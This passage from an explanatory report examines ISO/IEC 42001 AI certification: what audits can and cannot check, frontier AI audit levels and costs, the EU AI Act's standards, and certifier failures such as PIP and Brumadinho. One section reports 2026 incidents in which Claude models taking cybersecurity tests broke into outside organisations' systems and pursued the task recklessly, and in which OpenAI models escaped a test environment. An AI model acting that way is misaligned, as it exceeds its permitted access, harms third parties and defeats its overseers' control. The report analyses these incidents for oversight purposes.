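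To run a complete audit, the researchers invented a robot company, Meridian, and wrote its documents. Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, but only 49 of those 143 practices (34%) had strong enough evidence of monitoring, improvement and coordination to count as "high assurance". With other thresholds, the share ranged from 22% to 46%. Because the researchers made up both the company and the thresholds, these figures don't measure how common the gap is among real certificate holders. The ordinary audit also found seven major nonconformities, any of which would have prevented Meridian's certification until it was corrected.

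A study of a real system gives more direct support for testing. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed software that recognises emotions in faces, using a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The original model's documented accuracy looked acceptable, but when they rebuilt and tested it, its average confidence in its predictions was only 27%, and the data lacked the information on race and age needed to check fairness. Their improved model reached 68% accuracy, against a target of 60%, and 79% average confidence. If both numbers come from the same test data, the new model is overconfident, because it is right less often than its confidence implies. Testing therefore adds information, but someone competent still has to choose the measures and interpret the results.

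One objection to adding tests is that their results go out of date with the next update, which is the problem certification was supposed to avoid. Sector schemes also take years to write, and a general-purpose chatbot doesn't belong to any one sector. The best reply is that the management system can keep the tests current. The organisation can define which changes trigger a new test and who may release a product that fails, and the certifier can check whether staff followed those rules. This seems sensible for hiring software or warehouse robots, but it works less well if nobody knows yet how to test for the worst risks.

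### Certification as a check of the wrong thing

Developers of the most capable models face that difficulty. Suppose a developer's procedure requires staff to test whether a new model can help with cyberattacks. They run the test, the model does badly, a committee reviews the result and the company releases the model. But the testers used weak prompts, and a skilled attacker soon gets far more out of the model. An auditor who checks whether people followed the procedure would find nothing wrong.

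*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would go further. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, and concentrates on developers that keep their models' weights private. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to evaluate its practices. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or sabotage of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

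The proposal still calls for auditing the organisation as well as testing the product. Brundage and colleagues insist on examining the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor may examine the well-behaved public model while a riskier one runs internally. The company may change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination, and a well-protected public service is of little help if thieves can copy the model from a poorly protected server. Certificates with a narrow scope, like Changi Airport's, can lead people to overlook riskier systems that the auditor didn't examine.

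These audits differ from certification mainly in how much the auditors see and how far they rely on the company's word. Auditors would look at models, computing hardware and governance together. They would repeat some of the company's safety tests, attack the models, interview staff and compare internal decisions with the written policy. They could also choose their own measures of success, whereas a certification auditor largely works with criteria set by the client. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance and give cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

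| Level | Typical duration | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through a programming interface; some internal documents | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial view of the models' inner workings; safety documentation, decision records, staff across departments | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
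| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal communications | Very elaborate deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They cite a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as one of the first examples of level 1. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models could commit sabotage. Anthropic also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman. Neither assessment makes the other redundant, because METR examined a specific argument about what the models might do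 and Schellman examined the company's management system.

Critics can object that such audits would be expensive, would expose trade secrets and would need experts who are in short supply. Brundage and colleagues admit that there are no agreed, detailed criteria for them, so the audits could become another formality. They would also apply to only a few companies. Most of the certificate holders named so far, including Changi Airport and KPMG in India, don't develop frontier models, and a product recommender doesn't warrant a million-dollar audit.

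Brundage and colleagues propose different levels of audit for different stakes to address the objection about cost, and controlled access to address the one about secrecy, for example on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Like certification's defenders, they argue that without credible audits, careless developers can make the same safety claims as careful ones at lower cost. They also argue that an audit of a company that only uses frontier models, as many do, is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. A certified firm that builds its hiring tool on another company's language model can manage its supplier carefully and still inherit faults that neither it nor its certifier can see.

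The criticism that certification examines the wrong thing is therefore strongest for frontier developers. Their certificates are evidence of orderly administration, and a buyer needs other evidence about the models. For an ordinary business with a narrow application, the better criticism is that the audit doesn't include testing the application.

### The certificate's status under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets companies show that they meet its requirements by following harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Authorities can still challenge the company, but it doesn't have to prove from scratch that its approach is adequate.

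ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so a certificate creates no presumption of conformity, whoever issued it and whichever body accredited the issuer. Autischer and colleagues explain that it is a standard for management systems, not a technical specification for individual AI systems. Pötsch (2024), in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, cites an analysis by Soler Garrido and colleagues which found that the standard does not directly address the Act's specific requirements. DQS, which sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, tells readers that the standard "does not by itself confer compliance with the AI Act".

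The Act regulates particular systems, according to their purpose, and the companies that supply or use them. Software for ranking job applicants generally counts as high-risk. Its provider must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security, and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. Some records kept for ISO/IEC 42001 will be useful for this. But Dhiman (2026) warns in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* against treating legal conformity and voluntary certification as interchangeable, even where a table matches the standard's clauses to the Act's articles.

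CEN and CENELEC are preparing a standard specifically for the Act, prEN 18286, on the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers of high-risk AI. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own objectives and scope, but the European draft starts from the provider's legal duties. These include having procedures for testing the system before, during and after development, monitoring it once it is on the market and reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

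The "prEN" in prEN 18286 marks it as a draft, which CEN and CENELEC opened to comments and a vote by national standards bodies in October 2025. They then have to address the comments and approve and publish the standard, and the Commission has to cite it. Until then, following the draft creates no presumption either, and its text may change. A company that wants to rely on it should check the Official Journal for the citation rather than accept a certifier's word that the standard is "aligned" with the Act. Even after citation, the presumption would extend only to the duties the standard covers. A provider with an excellent quality management system would still have to show that its hiring software is accurate enough and that people can oversee it properly.

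Companies have more time for this than the Act originally gave them. Most high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 7 May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them as part of the Digital Omnibus package. According to Dhiman, the new date is 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

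## The evidence on the points in dispute

### Outcomes at certified organisations

Defenders of certification expect organisations that look for risks to find more of them and so to cause less harm. Nobody appears to have tested this for ISO/IEC 42001 by comparing errors or incidents at certified and uncertified organisations. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a way of scoring AI risks, cites studies by Mazzinghy and colleagues (2025) in logistics and Ranjbar and colleagues (2024) in clinical settings. They reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations implemented the standard. But customers may trust a company because it has a certificate, so their trust doesn't show that the company deserves it. The 2024 study also can't have followed organisations for long, since the standard was published in December 2023. Surve and colleagues list comparing audits of real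 organisations with independent technical findings as future work.

Researchers have studied older standards for longer, including OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required procedures but set no limit on bad outcomes, in this case injuries. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) used official injury data to compare certified and uncertified American workplaces.

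Certified workplaces could have fewer injuries because safer workplaces are more likely to seek certification (selection) or because certification makes them safer (improvement). If selection is the only reason, the certificate correctly identifies safer workplaces but hasn't made them safer. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared the change in injuries after certification with the change at similar uncertified workplaces. They found evidence of both. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and after certification, certified workplaces had about 20% fewer cases of injury and illness than expected without it.

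Either effect is useful to a buyer choosing a supplier, but only improvement would justify a government promoting certification to reduce accidents. According to Bureau Veritas, itself a certifier, the certification data came from the certifiers' association. The industry therefore had an interest in the result, though that doesn't make it wrong.

The 20% figure can't be applied to AI. American employers have to record serious injuries, and safety managers have known for decades how to prevent many of them, for example by putting guards on machines. When hiring software unfairly rejects an applicant, the applicant usually never finds out, and the company may not either. The study does answer the general objection that a standard which only regulates procedures can't be associated with better results.

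An average can also hide certificate holders that do very little. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts* found a small group of certified workplaces that put considerably less effort into safety than uncertified ones. Another small group had many procedures but did little prevention, which could be a sign of window dressing. The AI equivalent would be a company that keeps its risk register in good order but hardly ever tests its model.

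Aravind and Christmann (2011) found something similar for ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management. They looked at how well certified facilities had implemented the standard, not only whether they held the certificate. According to Ferron Vilchez's (2016) summary, certified facilities that had invested little in maintaining and updating their systems did not differ significantly in environmental performance from firms without the certificate. This doesn't prove that the two groups performed equally, because a small difference is hard to detect. But it is what one would expect if some firms got the certificate without adopting the practices, which Cihon and colleagues call symbol-substance decoupling. A buyer could not have distinguished these facilities from more careful ones by the certificate alone.

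### Auditors paid by the client

The best evidence on whether payment affects auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain industrial plants there had to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers made these changes:

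- They assigned the auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors partly for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the false reports came at least partly from the incentives, not just from a few dishonest firms.

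Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. For example, central payment might have achieved little without the repeated readings.

In ISO/IEC 42001 certification, as in the old system in Gujarat, the client chooses and pays the auditor. Accreditation adds a check, but a weaker one than the engineers provided. ANAB's assessors watch some audits, which they schedule months ahead, but they don't return later to repeat an audit without the certifier. Accreditation would be closer to the engineers' checks if the accreditor picked certified companies at random and sent its own team to audit them again.

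One reason to expect less dishonesty in AI certification than in Gujarat is that an international certifier could lose business in many other fields if an accreditor caught it falsifying reports. But AI auditors also have less need to lie, because they can be lenient without committing fraud. If an auditor writes down a false smoke reading, an engineer can prove the fraud by measuring again. It is much harder to disprove a generous judgement, such as accepting a thin risk assessment for hiring software as "adequate".

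SGS has a further possible conflict of interest because it sells courses, gap assessments and advice as well as certificates. Whether this breaks the consultancy ban depends on the client and the content. The exemption for public courses does not cover training for a single organisation, according to NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS* (2026). A gap assessment may reveal that a company has no procedure for assessing its AI's impact, but if SGS then drafted the procedure, it would be auditing its own work.

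SGS's offer of "advisory" services is not a breach in itself. SGS is a group of many companies, so one that the accredited entity doesn't control may be allowed to advise clients that SGS does not certify. If such a company has advised a client, waiting at least two years before certifying that client is a recognised way to protect impartiality under ISO/IEC 17021-1.

SGS's announcements do not describe a case in which it both advised and certified the same client on AI, and Cedars Digital got its advice from Deloitte. Even if SGS has broken no rules, it has a financial interest in keeping clients that buy several services and renew their certificates every three years. Its competitors also depend on fees from the companies they may have to fail.

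### A certified AI developer and its 2026 incidents

Anthropic is a useful case for checking whether audits reach the most serious risks, because it develops frontier models, has an accredited certificate and has published detailed accounts of failures. OpenAI had a serious incident in 2026 too, but it is doubtful that the company has the certificate. The think tank CEPA lists it as a certificate holder, but OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists information security and privacy standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* doesn't list ISO/IEC 42001 either.

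Anthropic (2025) described the scope of its certificate from Schellman only as "our AI management system" when announcing it. It said the certificate independently validated its framework for managing risks, including "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". Anthropic's help pages mention the certificate in an article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the programming interface. Neither description states whether the scope includes tests of unreleased models. A customer would have to check the certificate itself, which Anthropic makes available through its Trust Center.

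On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The models were taking tests in which they had to break into fictional computers. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests. Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

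Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day and searched 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment (how far they act as their developers intend). After a closer analysis, it concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. It wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

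A management system audit could have covered part of this. The standard's controls cover dealings with suppliers, so an auditor might have asked who checks that a partner's test environment is cut off from the internet, and then asked for the records. The auditor could also have looked at the risk assessment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a certified organisation must at least have written down that its AI system takes actions rather than only producing text. Whether Schellman's auditors asked such questions is not public.

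The models' behaviour was much harder for an auditor to check. Anthropic had never tested the models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. As with the Cruise taxi's manoeuvre, an auditor could have confirmed that staff followed the written plan without noticing the missing test.

The incidents do not prove that Schellman's audit was poor, because the certificate did not guarantee that no incident would happen, Anthropic developed the models involved after announcing it, and the tests may have been outside its scope. Anthropic's response does not prove that certification works either, although stopping the tests, telling those affected and setting new requirements for partners are the sort of corrections the standard calls for. OpenAI, which apparently did not hold the certificate, had disclosed its own incident first.

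Certifiers have to keep most information about clients confidential, so Schellman could have looked into the incidents without the public knowing. Outsiders would normally see a result only if Schellman suspended or withdrew the certificate. The registry of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, still listed the certificate on 1 December 2026. But *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) dates from October 2025, so it is weak evidence of what Schellman has done since. METR, the evaluator that earlier reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage, has agreed to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic is giving it access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information.

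### When certifiers get it wrong

Courts have examined certifiers' work most closely after disasters. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland was its notified body, a firm authorised under EU law to check medical device manufacturers, and had approved PIP's quality system.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records (Mezher, 2017, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*). But if they have evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, they must take all the steps needed to find out.

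French courts went on to disagree about TÜV Rheinland's liability:

- In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered it to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The judges said it should have noticed that PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made.
- In May 2021 the Paris appeal court also found it negligent, as Protard and Lough (2021), in *French court orders damages for victims of PIP breast implant scandal*, reported. But TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) points out that the court rejected the claims of many other plaintiffs.
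- In May 2023 the French Supreme Court issued four decisions on appeals from these conflicting judgments, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).
- In January 2024 a court awarded more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, or over €16,000 each on average. TÜV Rheinland's lawyer recommended an appeal, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024).

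Although PIP made a physical product, the judges in Aix identified a mistake that a management system auditor could make. Nobody had compared the purchasing records with the production records. An auditor of hiring software could similarly compare the list of model updates with the list of completed bias tests. If the company released 40 updates and tested 12, the auditor has found a problem without knowing how the model works.

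A dam holding waste from an iron ore mine of the Brazilian company Vale collapsed at Brumadinho in January 2019 and killed 270 people. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had certified this dam as stable four months earlier. ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin, says in *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026) that the subsidiary did so despite documented signs of serious structural problems. TÜV SÜD told Insurance Journal (2021) that it had no legal responsibility and believed that its subsidiary and Vale had complied with the laws and standards of the time.

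No court has yet decided whether TÜV SÜD is liable. Brazilian prosecutors charged two companies and 16 people in 2020, but hearings began only in February 2026 and are due to continue until May 2027, according to ECCHR's *Factsheet Brumadinho* (2026). In Munich, about 1,400 claimants are seeking about €600 million from TÜV SÜD. After three days of hearings in May 2026, the court decided to hear technical experts and witnesses, according to *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) by Pogust Goodhead, the claimants' lawyers. Munich prosecutors expected to finish a separate criminal investigation by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*.

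These cases apply only partly to AI management certificates. TÜV SÜD's subsidiary vouched for the dam itself, and TÜV Rheinland did a check that EU law required to protect patients. The law firm CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* warns that notified bodies may owe duties to patients and distributors with whom they have no contract, and that a manufacturer's fraud is not always a defence. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, and its certificates do not approve any product. An applicant rejected by a certified company's hiring software would therefore probably find it harder to sue the certifier than the women with PIP implants did, which would also reduce the certifier's legal risk from a careless audit.

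The closest well-documented parallel for SGS is a regulatory sanction under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme that issued carbon credits for cutting emissions in developing countries. SGS's British company checked projects for the scheme. In September 2009 the scheme's executive board suspended the company after an inspection found shortcomings in the company's internal reviews and in how it established that its staff were qualified. The board lifted the suspension within months. It also suspended DNV in November 2008 and TÜV SÜD in March 2010, so SGS was not an exception among the large certifiers. The case is relevant because accreditors also have to check the competence of auditors and the review of their work in AI certification. However, the sanction did not establish that anyone had been harmed, and it is too old to be evidence about SGS's AI auditors today.
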